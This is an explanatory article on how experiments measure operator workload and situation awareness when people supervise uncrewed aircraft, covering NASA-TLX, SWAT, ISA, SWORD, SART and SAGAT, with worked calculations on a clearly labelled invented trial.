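# Measuring workload and situation awareness in human-autonomy teaming experiments

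## Workload, situation awareness and how experiments measure them

In human-autonomy teaming, people share a task with systems that can act without step-by-step commands. For example, a fighter pilot might direct several uncrewed aircraft. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Huang, Cooke and colleagues, 2020) describes a future US Army armoured section in which seven soldiers ride in one crewed vehicle and operate two robotic vehicles from inside it. When armed forces test such systems, usually in a simulator first, they want to know how the operators are coping. Mental workload is the demand a task places on an operator relative to the operator's available mental resources. Situation awareness (SA) is perceiving what matters in the surroundings, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. No instrument measures either one directly, so experimenters infer them from what operators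 report, how they perform and how their bodies respond.

The US Air Force now has a practical reason to care about workload and situation awareness. It has ordered into production two designs of Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), uncrewed aircraft that will fly alongside crewed fighters. On 1 December 2026 Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, the military deputy in the service's acquisition office, warned a training and simulation conference that "we risk drowning people in the data once we get it all connected". He wanted the decisions left to the pilot to be simple, and the trial and error to happen in simulation before anyone's life depends on it. Trevithick (2026) reported in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* that it is still unclear how many CCAs one person will manage; past proposals range from three to eight per crewed fighter. Experiments could test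 whether three or eight would overwhelm a pilot, but the answer depends on how the experimenters define "overwhelmed".

### Mental workload

Researchers have never agreed on one definition of workload. Longo, Wickens and colleagues (2022) collected 68 definitions in *Human Mental Workload*. Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025), in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, sort definitions by whether they place the load in the task, the operator's effort, the resulting performance, or some interaction of these. If workload is defined only by the task, a novice and a veteran who each handle eight aircraft have the same workload. If it is defined by effort, they do not. The international standard ISO 10075-1 has separate terms for these two ideas. As *German version of subjective methods for measuring activation, mental workload, and attention* explains, mental stress means the outside influences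 on a person's mind, and mental strain means their immediate effect on that person.

Workload can be defined as demand relative to resources. The simplest version, which Babaei and colleagues trace to the psychologist Christopher Wickens, is the time a task requires divided by the time available. If each aircraft needs 12 seconds of its supervisor's attention every minute, three aircraft need 36 seconds, a ratio of 0.6. Five need the full minute, a ratio of 1. Eight need 96 seconds, a ratio of 1.6, so some of the work has to wait or go undone.

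While demand stays below capacity, the operator has what Wickens (2008), in *Multiple Resources and Mental Workload*, calls residual capacity, a reserve for unexpected events. When demand exceeds capacity, the operator is overloaded and performance breaks down. The red line is the workload level above which researchers expect performance to fail. Testers measure workload as well as scoring the mission because the score can hide differences in residual capacity. Operators may find the same number of targets with two displays, even though one display leaves half their attention free and the other leaves none. The scores will not differ until something goes wrong, such as a lost data link. The red line is hard to locate, and Wickens listed the lack of a single scale on which to place it among the field's unsolved problems.

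Too little work also causes problems. *The Underpinnings of Workload in Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, a NASA memorandum by Hooey, Kaber and colleagues (2017), describes operators of highly automated vehicles who have long periods of underload, which breed complacency, followed by sudden spikes in workload. An average can hide both conditions. An operator who spends 50 minutes at a time ratio of 0.2 and 10 minutes at 1.4 averages 0.4 for the hour, which looks comfortable.

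### Multiple resource theory

A time ratio treats attention as one undivided supply. Daniel Kahneman's influential model of 1973 did much the same, with a general pool of mental effort that all tasks share. But people can often do two things at once with little loss if the tasks are different enough, and Wickens proposed multiple resource theory to account for this. The theory divides mental resources along four dimensions:

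- Stage: perceiving and thinking draw on different resources from choosing and carrying out an action.
- Code: spatial material, such as a map, draws on different resources from words.
- Modality: hearing draws on different resources from seeing.
- Visual channel: focal vision, for reading and recognising objects, draws on different resources from ambient vision, for sensing orientation and movement.

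The more of these resources two tasks share, the more they interfere. Two visual tasks therefore interfere with each other more than a visual and an auditory task do, though the mixed pair still competes for some general perceptual capacity.

Wickens turned the idea into a simple score. Each task gets 0 for demand if it is automatic, 1 if easy and 2 if difficult, and the pair gets one more point for each dimension on which both tasks need the same resource. For example, an operator might search aerial images for vehicles (difficult, 2) while handling messages from headquarters (easy, 1). If the messages arrive as text, both tasks use perception, sight and focal vision and differ only in code, so the total is 3 + 3 = 6 out of a possible 8. If a voice reads the messages out, the tasks share only the stage (perception), and the total falls to 3 + 1 = 4. A designer can use these scores to rank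 arrangements, but not to judge whether performance at a score of 4 is good enough.

Wickens reports that a version of this model accounted for 98% of the variance in drivers' responses to hazards and 92% in their performance on a second task. The fit is impressive, but it covers only nine conditions, which combined three kinds of road with three ways of presenting the second task in a driving simulator. The model failed to predict lane keeping, partly because drivers put it ahead of everything else.

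The evidence from uncrewed vehicles is more mixed. In *Using Interference Models to Predict Performance in a Multiple-Task UAV Environment*, Wickens, Dixon and Chang (2003) had 36 student pilots fly simulated reconnaissance missions with one aircraft and with two. Some pilots had to watch gauges for system failures, while others heard an alarm. With two aircraft, the pilots with gauges detected 73% of the failures and took 10.9 seconds to do so, while those with the alarm detected 98% in 3.9 seconds. Separate resources for sight and hearing could explain the gap, but a sudden sound could also have this effect because it captures attention wherever the eyes are. The pilots with the alarm did not find more of the camouflaged targets on the ground, although a simple reading of the theory suggests they should have. The experimenters concluded that some of their data fitted multiple resources,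 some fitted a single pool, and some fitted a mind that handles one task at a time.

In a smaller experiment, *Investigation of Multiple Resource Theory Design Principles on Robot Teleoperation*, eleven people, most of them first responders, steered a robot through a search for threats while doing a memory test. The tasks were presented visually or through sound, and neither workload nor performance differed significantly between the arrangements. Eleven people are too few to rule out a moderate effect. On this evidence, there is a good case for presenting alarms as sound and a weaker one for other kinds of information.

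### Situation awareness

The most widely used account of SA, by the human-factors engineer Mica Endsley, divides it into three levels. For example, an operator might be supervising four uncrewed aircraft that are searching a valley. At level 1, perception, the operator notices that the third aircraft is down to 30% of its fuel. At level 2, comprehension, the operator understands that 30% is too little to finish the search and still get home against the wind. At level 3, projection, the operator foresees that when this aircraft turns back in about ten minutes, no aircraft will be covering the road where a convoy is due.

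An operator can succeed at one level of situation awareness and fail at the next. For example, someone who can recite every fuel reading may still be surprised when an aircraft turns for home, but would get a perfect score on a test that covers only the readings.

SA and workload affect each other because noticing, understanding and projecting all take mental resources. *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* (Endsley, Dixon and colleagues, 2024) found that SA fell by about 20% as workload rose when people operated uncrewed vehicles on an inspection task. But workload and SA can also be low together. An operator who has missed a threat may feel relaxed because they see nothing to respond to, and an experimenter who measured only workload would mistake this for a good sign.

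### Automation and supervisory control

The degree of automation is how much of a task the machine does, from gathering information to carrying out an action, and it determines what is left for the person to do. Hooey and colleagues use an established division of tasks into four functions, any of which a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. For an aircraft looking for vehicles, software that points the camera automates acquisition, and software that draws a box around a likely vehicle automates analysis. If the software also recommends which vehicle to inspect first, it automates part of the decision, and if it sends the aircraft there unprompted, it automates action too.

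As automation increases, operators move from manual control towards supervisory control, in which they set goals, monitor the machine and step in when something goes wrong. In the 2003 experiment, some student pilots steered by twisting a joystick, while others typed in coordinates and let the autopilot fly the route. Supervisory control makes it conceivable for one person to run several vehicles. In 2017 Hooey and colleagues noted that a single large drone such as the Predator still needed several operators, whereas its users wanted one operator to run several drones. They also warned that monitoring can demand more of an operator than direct control does. Researchers still dispute whether automation lowers workload or only shifts it.

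### Four kinds of measure, and how to judge them

Military researchers in this field study workload more than any other outcome. Teo, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2018), in *Human-Agent Teaming*, reviewed 74 studies by US military laboratories and found that 46 measured workload, in 13 different ways. They also describe two experiments that used the same task, in which operators examined images and released weapons. One team used its own rating scale and found that the level of automation affected workload. The other used a different measure and found no significant effect, so it is unclear from these results whether the automation mattered.

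The measures fall into four kinds:

- Ratings: operators score their own workload or awareness, most often on the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire on six sources of workload.
- Questions about the situation: the experimenter asks operators what is going on and checks the answers, either with the simulation frozen and its displays blank, as in the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), or while the task runs and the displays stay visible, as in the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), which scores reply time.
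- Secondary tasks: operators take on an extra task, such as pressing a button at each tone, and their performance on it shows how much capacity the main task leaves free.
- Eye and body signals: sensors record pupil size, gaze, heartbeat or brain activity, which tend to change with mental effort.

Researchers judge all of these measures by much the same tests. A measure is sensitive if it changes when the demand or awareness it is meant to track changes. If operators give the same ratings when supervising two aircraft and then six, either the extra four were no burden or the scale is insensitive. Experimenters therefore try a measure on differences they are already sure of. A measure is reliable if it gives a similar result when the same person repeats the same task.

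A measure has convergent validity if it agrees with other measures of the same thing. When two measures, or a measure and performance, move in opposite directions, researchers call this a dissociation, and some take frequent dissociations as a sign that workload and SA are not single, real quantities. A useful measure should also predict performance, so operators who score badly on it should be the ones who later miss targets or lose aircraft. This criterion matters most to a commander, and a measure can meet the others but still fail to predict performance.

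The remaining criterion is intrusiveness, or how much taking a measurement disturbs the task. Keeping intrusiveness low often conflicts with the other criteria. A questionnaire after the mission doesn't disturb the task, but it gives little information about when the task was hard. A secondary task measures spare capacity directly, but Longo and colleagues warn that it can impair the main task. They recommend combining ratings, performance and physiological signals, and found that few studies do so.

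### An invented trial

The worked examples use an invented trial with invented figures. Twelve operators each fly two 60-minute simulated missions, supervising four uncrewed aircraft that search for vehicles on the ground. An AI aid marks likely targets in the aircraft's images in one mission, while the operators search the images unaided in the other. The operators decide whether to report a target in both missions, so the aid automates analysis but not decision or action. Six operators fly with the aid first, and the other six fly without it first. The testers want to know whether the aid changes workload and SA.

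Every operator worked both with and without the aid, so each operator's ratings could be compared with their own, which largely removes the effect of differences in how people use rating scales. One operator may rate an ordinary mission 40 out of 100 and another may rate it 75, and Longo and colleagues caution against comparing such ratings between people on an absolute scale. If six operators had received the aid and the other six had not, these differences could have distorted the comparison.

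Testing every operator in both conditions gives a more precise comparison than splitting them into two groups. Suppose ratings have a standard deviation of σ = 20 points across operators, and the two ratings from any one operator correlate at ρ = 0.7. With two separate groups of six, the variance of the difference between the group means is 2σ²/6 = 133, which gives a standard error of about 11.5 points. With all twelve operators in both conditions, the variance is 2σ²(1 − ρ)/12 = 20 and the standard error is about 4.5. A true difference of 10 points would be indistinguishable from noise in the first design but would probably show in the second. Matching that precision with separate groups would take 40 operators in each, and few armed forces can spare 80 trained drone operators for a simulator study.

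The drawback of testing each operator both with and without the aid is that the first mission can affect the second, so the testers balance the order. Suppose the aid lowers ratings by 10 points and practice lowers every operator's second rating by 6. Operators who get the aid second then show a drop of 16 points with it, those who get it first show a drop of only 4, and the average over the two equal groups is the correct 10. Balancing works here because practice lowers the second rating equally in both groups. It fails if the carryover depends on which condition came first, for example if operators who begin with the aid come to rely on it and search carelessly once it is gone, while those who begin without it carry over no such habit. The testers can look for this by comparing only the first missions, six operators against six, but with a standard error of 11.5 points they would detect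 only a large distortion.

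## Rating scales: NASA-TLX and its alternatives

The most direct way to find out how hard operators worked is to ask them. Most researchers who do so use the NASA-TLX, and Babaei and colleagues report that the chapter that introduced it has been cited more than 19,000 times. Ratings take almost no effort to collect, but they depend on what operators notice and remember, and on how they use a scale.

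### How the NASA-TLX works

In the 1980s, Sandra Hart of NASA and Lowell Staveland of San Jose State University wanted a workload scale whose ratings varied less from person to person. People who did the same task often rated its workload very differently, because one was thinking of time pressure and another of effort or stress. *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, their 1988 chapter, describes how they started with 19 possible factors and asked people in a wide range of occupations whether each one amounted to workload. For at least 14 of them, more than 60% said yes.

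Hart and Staveland then collected ratings of nine factors, and of overall workload, after tasks ranging from memory tests to simulated flight. Sixteen experiments with 247 people produced 3,461 sets of ratings. Before each experiment, people also compared the factors in pairs to show which mattered most to their own idea of workload. Averages weighted by these choices varied about 20% less between people than the single overall ratings did, but they were hardly any better at detecting changes in the task. Hart and Staveland reasoned that workload has different causes in different tasks, so the weights should describe the task as well as the person. They cut the factors to six and proposed that people choose the weights after doing the task.

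Three of the six NASA-TLX subscales (mental, physical and temporal demand) cover what the task requires, and the other three (effort, frustration and performance) cover how the operator responded. After a mission, the operator marks each subscale on a line from 0 to 100, in steps of 5. The operator then goes through the 15 possible pairs of subscales and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. A subscale's weight is the number of times the operator picked it, from 0 to 5, and the six weights add up to 15. To get the overall score, testers multiply each rating by its weight, add the products and divide by 15. Many testers skip the pairs and average the six ratings, which gives the raw NASA-TLX.

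Suppose one of the twelve operators in the invented trial gives these answers after searching the images unaided:

| Subscale | What the operator rates | Rating | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | Thinking, deciding, remembering, searching | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Temporal demand | Time pressure from the pace of the task | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Effort | How hard they had to work to perform as they did | 65 | 3 | 195 |
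| Frustration | Insecurity, irritation, stress | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Performance | Success in the task (0 is good, 100 is poor) | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Physical demand | Pushing, pulling, turning, controlling | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 295 | 15 | 985 |

The weighted score is 985/15 = 65.7, and the raw score is 295/6 = 49.2. Almost half of the 16.5-point gap comes from physical demand, which has a sixth of the weight in the raw score and none in the weighted one. Without it, the raw average would be 57.0. The rest of the gap exists because this operator gave the heaviest weights to the subscales with the highest ratings. If the order of the weights had been reversed, the same six ratings would have produced a weighted score of 32.7.

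According to *Investigating the Task Load* (2025), researchers usually justify the raw version by its speed and its high correlation with the weighted one. Two scores can correlate almost perfectly and still differ by 16 points, so the correlation does not justify comparing a raw score with a weighted one. In *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, Hart (2006) found 29 studies that compared the two versions. Hart concluded that researchers could choose either, because the raw version was more sensitive in some studies, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in the rest.

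### What counts as a high score

The operator's weighted score of 65.7 can be compared with two collections of published scores. Babaei and colleagues report that in 2015 Grier gathered 1,173 scores from 237 papers, ranging from 6.21 to 88.5. In 2021 Hertzum reviewed 556 papers, whose scores were spread symmetrically around an average of 42. The weighted score is well above Hertzum's average, and the raw score is only a little above it.

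Neither collection provides a safe limit, because neither shows the score at which people began to fail. An average of 42 describes only the tasks that researchers happened to study. Typical scores also vary with the type of task, the technology, the operators' expertise and whether the study took place in a laboratory. Even the bottom of the scale is uncertain, since Grier found two groups that averaged 12.0 and 14.8 after doing nothing but wait.

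Published scores are also hard to compare because researchers use different versions and often don't say which. Babaei and colleagues examined 75 papers from the main conference on human-computer interaction. Only 14 reported using the raw version and two the weighted one, while 14 had altered the scales. The medium can also affect scores. In one of Hart and Staveland's experiments, people gave ratings 7 points higher on a computer than on paper, although the tasks ranked in much the same order.

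More fundamentally, ratings depend on what people compare the task with. Someone who has just supervised eight aircraft may rate supervising four as easy, while someone who has only supervised two may rate the same mission as exhausting. Hart therefore thought researchers were still a long way from a red line on the NASA-TLX that would apply across tasks. Comparing each operator's own ratings in the invented trial is still valid, provided the testers use the same version, form and instructions both times.

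### Objections to the scoring

Operators can express much less through the weights than it appears. Virtanen, Mansikka and colleagues (2021) point out in *Weight watchers* that anyone whose 15 choices are consistent ends up with weights of 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, whatever the task. The most important subscale then gets a third of the total weight, and the least important gets none. If an operator finds five sources of workload equally important and the sixth slightly less so, the sixth still gets no weight. Operators can give several subscales equal weight only by contradicting themselves, for example by choosing effort over frustration, frustration over time pressure, and time pressure over effort.

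The Swing method is one of the replacements that Virtanen and colleagues propose. The operator gives 100 points to the most important subscale and 0 to 99 to the less important ones, with ties allowed. The testers then divide each subscale's points by the total to get its weight. If the operator in the example gives 100 points each to mental and temporal demand, 80 to effort, 50 to frustration, 40 to performance and 10 to physical demand, the score is 61.8 instead of 65.7. In *Streamlining NASA Task Load Index for Simulated Fighter Missions* (Mansikka and Virtanen, 2026), 20 fighter pilots weighted the subscales this way, and their weights for mental demand ranged from 0.14 to 0.49. The maximum weight under the original method is 0.33.

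Weights of any kind may not be worth the trouble. Hart and Staveland reported that weighted scores varied less between people than plain averages did. But Babaei and colleagues cite a 1991 analysis in which Nygren attributed the improvement over a single rating to averaging several ratings, not to the weights. They say researchers now recommend the raw, unweighted version. Virtanen and colleagues consider it justified only when the six subscales matter about equally, which is doubtful for someone who sits at a console and hardly moves.

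The performance subscale runs in the opposite direction to what many people expect. On the other five subscales, a higher number means more of what the subscale is named for, but on performance 0 means good and 100 means poor. Hart and Staveland already knew that this could confuse people who gave their ratings aloud. In a University of Virginia dissertation, *Tipping the Scales*, Taylor (2026) found that the reversed scale contributes to confusion and wrong answers. If the operator in the example means "fairly good" but marks 70 instead of 30, the raw score rises by 6.7 points and the weighted score by 2.7. One such slip among twelve operators raises the group's average raw score by only about half a point, but its average on the performance subscale by 3.3.

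Even when operators read the scale correctly, performance fits poorly in a workload score. An operator may have to work much harder to keep finding targets, and the good performance rating then pulls the total down even though workload has risen. In *The National Aviation and Space Agency Task Load Index (NASA-TLX)*, Helton, Jackson and colleagues (2022) replaced the performance item with one about the demand of monitoring one's own performance, and the frustration item with one about emotional demand. Their statistical tests favoured the new version. They also suggested dropping physical demand, because it may not make sense to add it to mental demands.

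Other objections concern arithmetic on the scores. A score of 80 does not mean a third more workload than a score of 60. Hart and Staveland conceded that the steps on the scale might not be equal. Babaei and colleagues cite evidence from Estes that ratings follow an S-shaped curve as workload rises, so the step from 3 to 4 may represent a different increase from the step from 4 to 5. In the invented trial, the aid might lower one operator's score from 90 to 80 and another's from 50 to 40, but the reductions in workload may not be equal. Babaei and colleagues recommend statistical methods that use the order of the ratings without assuming equal steps.

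Bolton, Biltekoff and Humphrey (2023) found in *The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index* that analysts can usually treat the steps on a subscale as equal when they study a population, but should rely only on the order of the ratings when they study one person. They also concluded that neither the weighted score nor the raw one is mathematically meaningful, so conclusions drawn from either can depend on an arbitrary choice of numbers. For example, an operator might rate mental demand 80 and frustration 40 in one mission, and 60 and 55 in the next. The averages are 60 and 57.5, so the first mission looks harder. If only the order of the ratings on each subscale matters, the testers could just as well record the 55 as 65. The second average then becomes 62.5, and the second mission looks harder.

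Bolton and colleagues therefore advise analysts to keep the six subscales separate. Babaei and colleagues, by contrast, regard the overall score as the measure of workload and criticise researchers who never calculate it, since Hart and Staveland chose the subscales for how well they tracked overall workload. *Associations among workload dimensions, performance, and situational characteristics* (Hertzum, 2022) partly supports both views, having found across 384 papers that the subscales were associated but somewhat independent.

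Analyzing the six NASA-TLX ratings separately also raises the risk of a false positive. With six independent tests at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one is 26%. Testers can avoid most of this problem by stating before the trial which score will decide the question, while still publishing all six ratings.

Even with these repairs, one rating still has to represent a whole mission. It could reflect the worst moment, the average or the total amount of work, and Babaei and colleagues report that researchers do not know how much each contributes. This matters when comparing aids, because one that removes the worst five minutes of an hour helps operators differently from one that makes the other 55 slightly less demanding. Operators can also rate only what they still remember, which further distorts the rating.

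### Two tests of the scale

Babaei and colleagues ran an online experiment to see whether NASA-TLX scores rise when a task gets harder. People typed sentences with only the space bar. Groups of letters lit up in turn, and they pressed the bar when the group they needed was lit. Each group stayed lit for one second in the easy version and half a second in the hard version. Each person did only one version. Of the 188 people who started, 100 finished, and the researchers analysed data from 98.

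People in the hard version needed 11.81 scan steps to enter a character, against 5.64 in the easy version. Yet the average raw NASA-TLX score was slightly lower for the hard version (48) than for the easy one (52), the opposite of what was expected, though the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.19). The 17-item Multiple Resources Questionnaire did not detect the difference in difficulty either. The two questionnaires correlated at only 0.23, which is weak for measures that are supposed to capture the same thing, and neither predicted typing performance well.

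The NASA-TLX did better on reliability. Answers to its six items were reasonably consistent with each other (Cronbach's alpha = 0.74). Participants also did the typing task twice, once after an easy memory test and once after a hard one, and were told to rate only the typing. The average ratings were nearly the same (49.9 and 50.6), as they should be if the scale measures only the typing, though an insensitive scale would also produce this result.

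The experiment is a serious warning, but two features limit what it proves. Each person tried only one version of the typing task and had nothing to compare it with, and Hart and Staveland never claimed that ratings made without a common reference would be comparable. The difference in difficulty may also have been smaller than the scan counts suggest, because 5.64 steps at one second each take 5.6 seconds and 11.81 steps at half a second each take 5.9 seconds, so the two groups typed at almost the same speed. The result is most relevant to trials that give a new system to one group of operators and the old system to another.

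Mansikka and Virtanen asked whether fighter pilots need to answer all six NASA-TLX items. They used ratings from 716 missions that 20 combat-ready F/A-18 pilots flew as routine simulator training, and excluded five as outliers. Physical demand averaged 13.7 out of 100, while the other subscales averaged between 41 and 55. A principal component analysis, which looks for ratings that rise and fall together, grouped mental demand, temporal demand and frustration in one cluster and performance and effort in another. Physical demand fitted poorly in both clusters.

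The researchers then compared shorter versions with the full raw score. The average of mental demand, temporal demand and frustration had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the full score, and the average of all items except physical demand had a rank correlation of 0.98. The researchers recommend the three-item version when time is short and the five-item version when testers need more detail. The five-item version saves about a sixth of the time.

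These correlations are inflated because the full score includes the items in the short one. Even if the six ratings were uncorrelated and equally variable, an average of three would correlate with the average of all six at √(3/6) = 0.71, and an average of five at √(5/6) = 0.91. The study therefore shows that a short version can stand in for the long one, but not that either measures workload, and Mansikka and Virtanen call for comparisons with independent measures. Dropping physical demand from a simulator study looks safe, but dropping effort is riskier in a trial of an AI aid, because the testers may want to know whether operators got the same results with less effort.

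### Why testers still use it

Despite these criticisms, the NASA-TLX remains in use because it is easy to administer and often works. Hart and Staveland found that people needed less than a minute for the six ratings and no more than two minutes for the weights. NASA distributes the questionnaire as an app and on paper, so testers can use it in a vehicle or a tent where they could not set up laboratory equipment.

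NASA-TLX has also detected many workload differences that researchers were sure existed. When Hart and Staveland changed the pace of a simulated supervisory task, average ratings ranged from 47 to 73. When people repeated their ratings four weeks later, the two sets correlated at 0.83. Hart reviewed 550 studies from the scale's first two decades and judged it reliably sensitive to the changes that mattered in experiments. The studies were not a random sample, and Hart had an obvious interest in the result. Hart acknowledges a problem that no such review can avoid: when ratings don't change, it is almost impossible to know whether the scale missed a real difference in workload or there was none.

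The subscales can also help testers identify a cause. If the AI aid in the invented trial lowers mental demand by 20 points but raises frustration by 15, the overall score will hardly move, so the testers will learn more from the two subscales. They might then ask whether the aid's false alarms irritated the operators.

### Other workload scales

Several other scales avoid one of the NASA-TLX's weaknesses but bring problems of their own.

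The Subjective Workload Assessment Technique (SWAT) addresses the problem of unequal intervals. Operators rate only time load, mental effort and psychological stress, each as low, medium or high. Before the experiment, they sort all 27 combinations of these levels from least to most workload, and a statistical procedure called conjoint analysis turns each person's ordering into a scale with equal steps. Hart and Staveland acknowledged this advantage but found the sorting tedious and three levels too coarse, since most tasks fall in the middle. The procedure also assumes that the three factors are independent, but similar factors were strongly correlated in Hart and Staveland's data. They were promoting a rival scale, but they also criticized an early version of their own. In one tracking experiment, a change in difficulty that clearly affected performance explained 9% of the variance in their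 weighted scores and 6% in SWAT scores, and they considered both figures too low.

The Bedford Workload Scale produces a single number. Pilots first answer a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether they could complete the task and whether the workload was tolerable, and their answers lead them to a small group of ratings on a ten-point scale. The rating descriptions refer largely to spare capacity, which is close to what a commander wants to know. A Bedford rating cannot show whether time pressure or frustration caused the workload.

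With Instantaneous Self-Assessment (ISA), operators give a quick rating, typically from 1 to 5, at intervals during the task. If an operator in the invented trial answers every five minutes, the testers get twelve ratings per mission. Ten 2s and two 5s average only 2.5, but the testers can see when the 5s occurred and check what the aircraft were doing. But each question interrupts the operator, and an overloaded operator may answer late or not at all, so the ratings the testers most need are the most likely to be missing.

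In the Subjective Workload Dominance technique (SWORD), operators finish all the conditions, then compare them in pairs and judge how much more workload one involved than the other. The testers convert these judgements into each condition's share of the workload, with each operator's shares adding up to 1. SWORD suits a choice between three displays, for example, but operators have to remember all of them, and the shares do not show whether the workload was high or low overall.

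*Impact of communication delays on pilot workload and performance in RPAS landings* (Rehder, Oliveira and colleagues, 2025) used three of these methods in one experiment. Eighteen Brazilian Air Force pilots landed a simulated remotely piloted aircraft at an unfamiliar airport, with a two-second delay between each command and the aircraft's response. Each pilot flew three times through a series of green rings, with a different head-up display each time. The pilots gave ISA ratings during the flights, completed the NASA-TLX after each flight, and compared the flights with SWORD at the end. The delay was the same in all three flights, so despite its title, the study cannot show how delay affects workload.

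The researchers correlated the ratings with the pilots' average distance from the centres of the rings. The correlation was 0.42 for ISA, 0.26 for the NASA-TLX and 0.19 for SWORD, so pilots who flew less accurately tended to report somewhat more workload. The sample of 54 flights is too small to show that ISA, which was rated during the flight, is the best of the three. Even if every flight were independent, and three flights by the same pilot are not, the 95% confidence interval for the ISA correlation would run from about 0.17 to 0.62, which includes the other two correlations.

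SWORD was also at a disadvantage in this comparison because each pilot's three scores add up to 1 (one pilot's were 0.25, 0.06 and 0.69). The scores therefore cannot reflect whether one pilot found the whole exercise harder than another, although differences between pilots probably account for much of the variation in accuracy.

### Rating one's own situation awareness

Operators can rate their situation awareness as well as their workload. The best-known scale is the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), which dates from around 1990 and drew on what military aircrew reported about their own awareness. In its usual form, operators rate ten items from 1 to 7 after a mission. The items fall into three groups:

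- Demand on attention: how unstable, complex and variable the situation was.
- Supply of attention: how alert the operator was, how well they concentrated and divided their attention, and how much mental capacity they had to spare.
- Understanding: how much information the operator received, how good it was and how familiar the situation was.

Testers add up the ratings in each group and calculate SA = understanding − (demand − supply). For example, an operator with 14 for understanding, 15 for demand and 19 for supply scores 14 − (15 − 19) = 18. Possible scores run from −14 to 46.

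The SART formula mixes awareness with workload. If the AI aid makes the mission feel simpler and demand falls from 15 to 10, the operator's SART score rises from 18 to 23, even if they understand the situation no better than before. Testers who use SART should therefore look at the understanding ratings separately. A more basic limitation of those ratings is that people cannot report what they failed to notice. An operator who never saw a vehicle at the edge of the search area has no reason to rate their understanding as low, and may well feel more confident than a colleague who saw it and is still working out where it is going.

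## Questions about the situation: SAGAT and its alternatives

Testers can avoid the blind spot in self-ratings by asking operators factual questions about the situation and checking the answers. The best-known method is SAGAT, which Mica Endsley developed in the late 1980s. A Google Scholar search for its name returned 1,850 papers, compared with 708 for SART and 367 for SPAM (de Winter, Eisma and colleagues, 2018, *Situation awareness based on eye movements in relation to the task environment*).

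### How SAGAT works

Testers begin by working out what the operator needs to know. They list the operator's goals, the decisions that each goal involves and the information that each decision requires. An operator in the invented trial wants to search the whole area before fuel runs out, so they must decide where to send each aircraft, and for that they need to know its position, its fuel and how much ground it still has to cover. The testers turn these needs into questions. Suppose they write twelve, including these six:

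| SA level | Question | Where the correct answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Perception | How much fuel does aircraft 3 have left? | Simulator's record, give or take 5 percentage points |
| 1. Perception | Where is aircraft 2? (Mark a blank map.) | Simulator's record, give or take 500 metres |
| 2. Comprehension | Which aircraft has too little fuel to finish its search? | Calculation from the simulator's record |
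| 2. Comprehension | Which vehicle found so far most endangers the convoy? | Judgement of an expert who can see everything |
| 3. Projection | If you give no command, what will aircraft 1 do next: stay on course, start a new search leg or fly home? | The autopilot's stored plan |
| 3. Projection | Which road will no aircraft be watching in ten minutes? | A copy of the simulation, run forward |

The question about aircraft 1 tests whether the operator can predict what the autonomy will do. If the autopilot turns for home at 25% fuel, an operator who has seen that the aircraft has 26% left but doesn't know the rule will probably answer incorrectly. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*, a 2023 paper for military testers, predicts that SA will become harder and more important to measure as systems gain automation and AI.

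None of the six questions mentions the AI aid, because operators answer the same questions in both missions. The testers could also ask which of the aid's marks are false alarms, but they would have no answers from the unaided mission for comparison. According to *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars*, questions should be clear, concern only things that matter to the operator's SA, and have answers that are easy to judge right or wrong.

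Endsley set out rules for the rest of the procedure in a chapter of *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (Garland and Endsley, 1995). Testers choose the freeze times at random, because people in earlier studies worked out the pattern when freezes came at fixed times or with particular events, and could prepare for them. Testers also avoid freezes in the first three to five minutes, so that operators can build up a picture of the situation, and keep freezes at least a minute apart. In one mission of the invented trial, the freezes might come at minutes 14, 31 and 52.

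At each freeze, the simulation stops, the displays go blank and the operator answers six of the twelve questions, which the computer picks at random. Operators who are unsure should guess, since people also rely on experience and reasonable assumptions in real work. After two minutes the simulation resumes, whether or not they have finished. Drawing from all twelve questions keeps operators from gaming the test. If the testers asked only about vehicles, where the aid should help, operators would learn to watch for vehicles and neglect fuel. Their SA would appear to improve even though they had only shifted their attention.

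The testers mark each answer right or wrong. If aircraft 3 has 30% of its fuel left, any answer from 25% to 35% is right. A question the operator skips counts as wrong.

This scoring compares the operator with someone who knows everything, which may be unfair. In the same volume, Charles Billings describes Richard Pew's distinction between ideal awareness, the best attainable from the available information, and the awareness a person actually has. Suppose four vehicles are in the valley, but one is under trees where no camera has seen it. An operator who reports three is wrong about the valley but has understood everything on the displays. Better training might help an operator who misses a visible vehicle, but not one whose sensors never found it. Testers can tell the two cases apart if they also record what the displays showed at each freeze.

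### What 18 answers can show

Three freezes with six questions each give 18 answers per operator per mission. Suppose the average operator gets 13 right with the aid (72%) and 11 right without it (61%).

For one operator, the standard error of a proportion p is √(p(1 − p)/18), which is about 11 percentage points in either mission. The difference between the two missions has a standard error of about 16 points. An operator who improves from 11 right answers to 13 may have been luckier the second time, so the testers should not use these scores to judge individuals.

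The twelve operators together give 216 answers per condition, 156 of them correct with the aid and 132 without it. The difference is still 11.1 points, but its standard error is now 4.54 points, so z = 11.1/4.54 = 2.4. If the aid made no difference, a gap this large in either direction would occur less than 2% of the time.

That calculation assumes the 216 answers are independent, but they are not. An operator who has spent the last minute dealing with a lost data link will probably get several questions wrong at the same freeze. If an operator's answers within a freeze correlate at 0.2, the variance of the total grows by a factor of 1 + (6 − 1) × 0.2 = 2. The 216 answers then contain as much information as 108 independent ones, and z falls to 1.7, which is no longer significant at the usual 5% level. Lasting differences in ability between operators affect the comparison less, because every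 operator flies both missions.

It is safer to calculate one difference for each operator and test whether the twelve differences average more than zero. With the same clustering, their standard deviation would be about 22 points and the standard error of their average 22/√12 = 6.4 points. That gives t = 1.7, short of the 2.2 needed with twelve operators.

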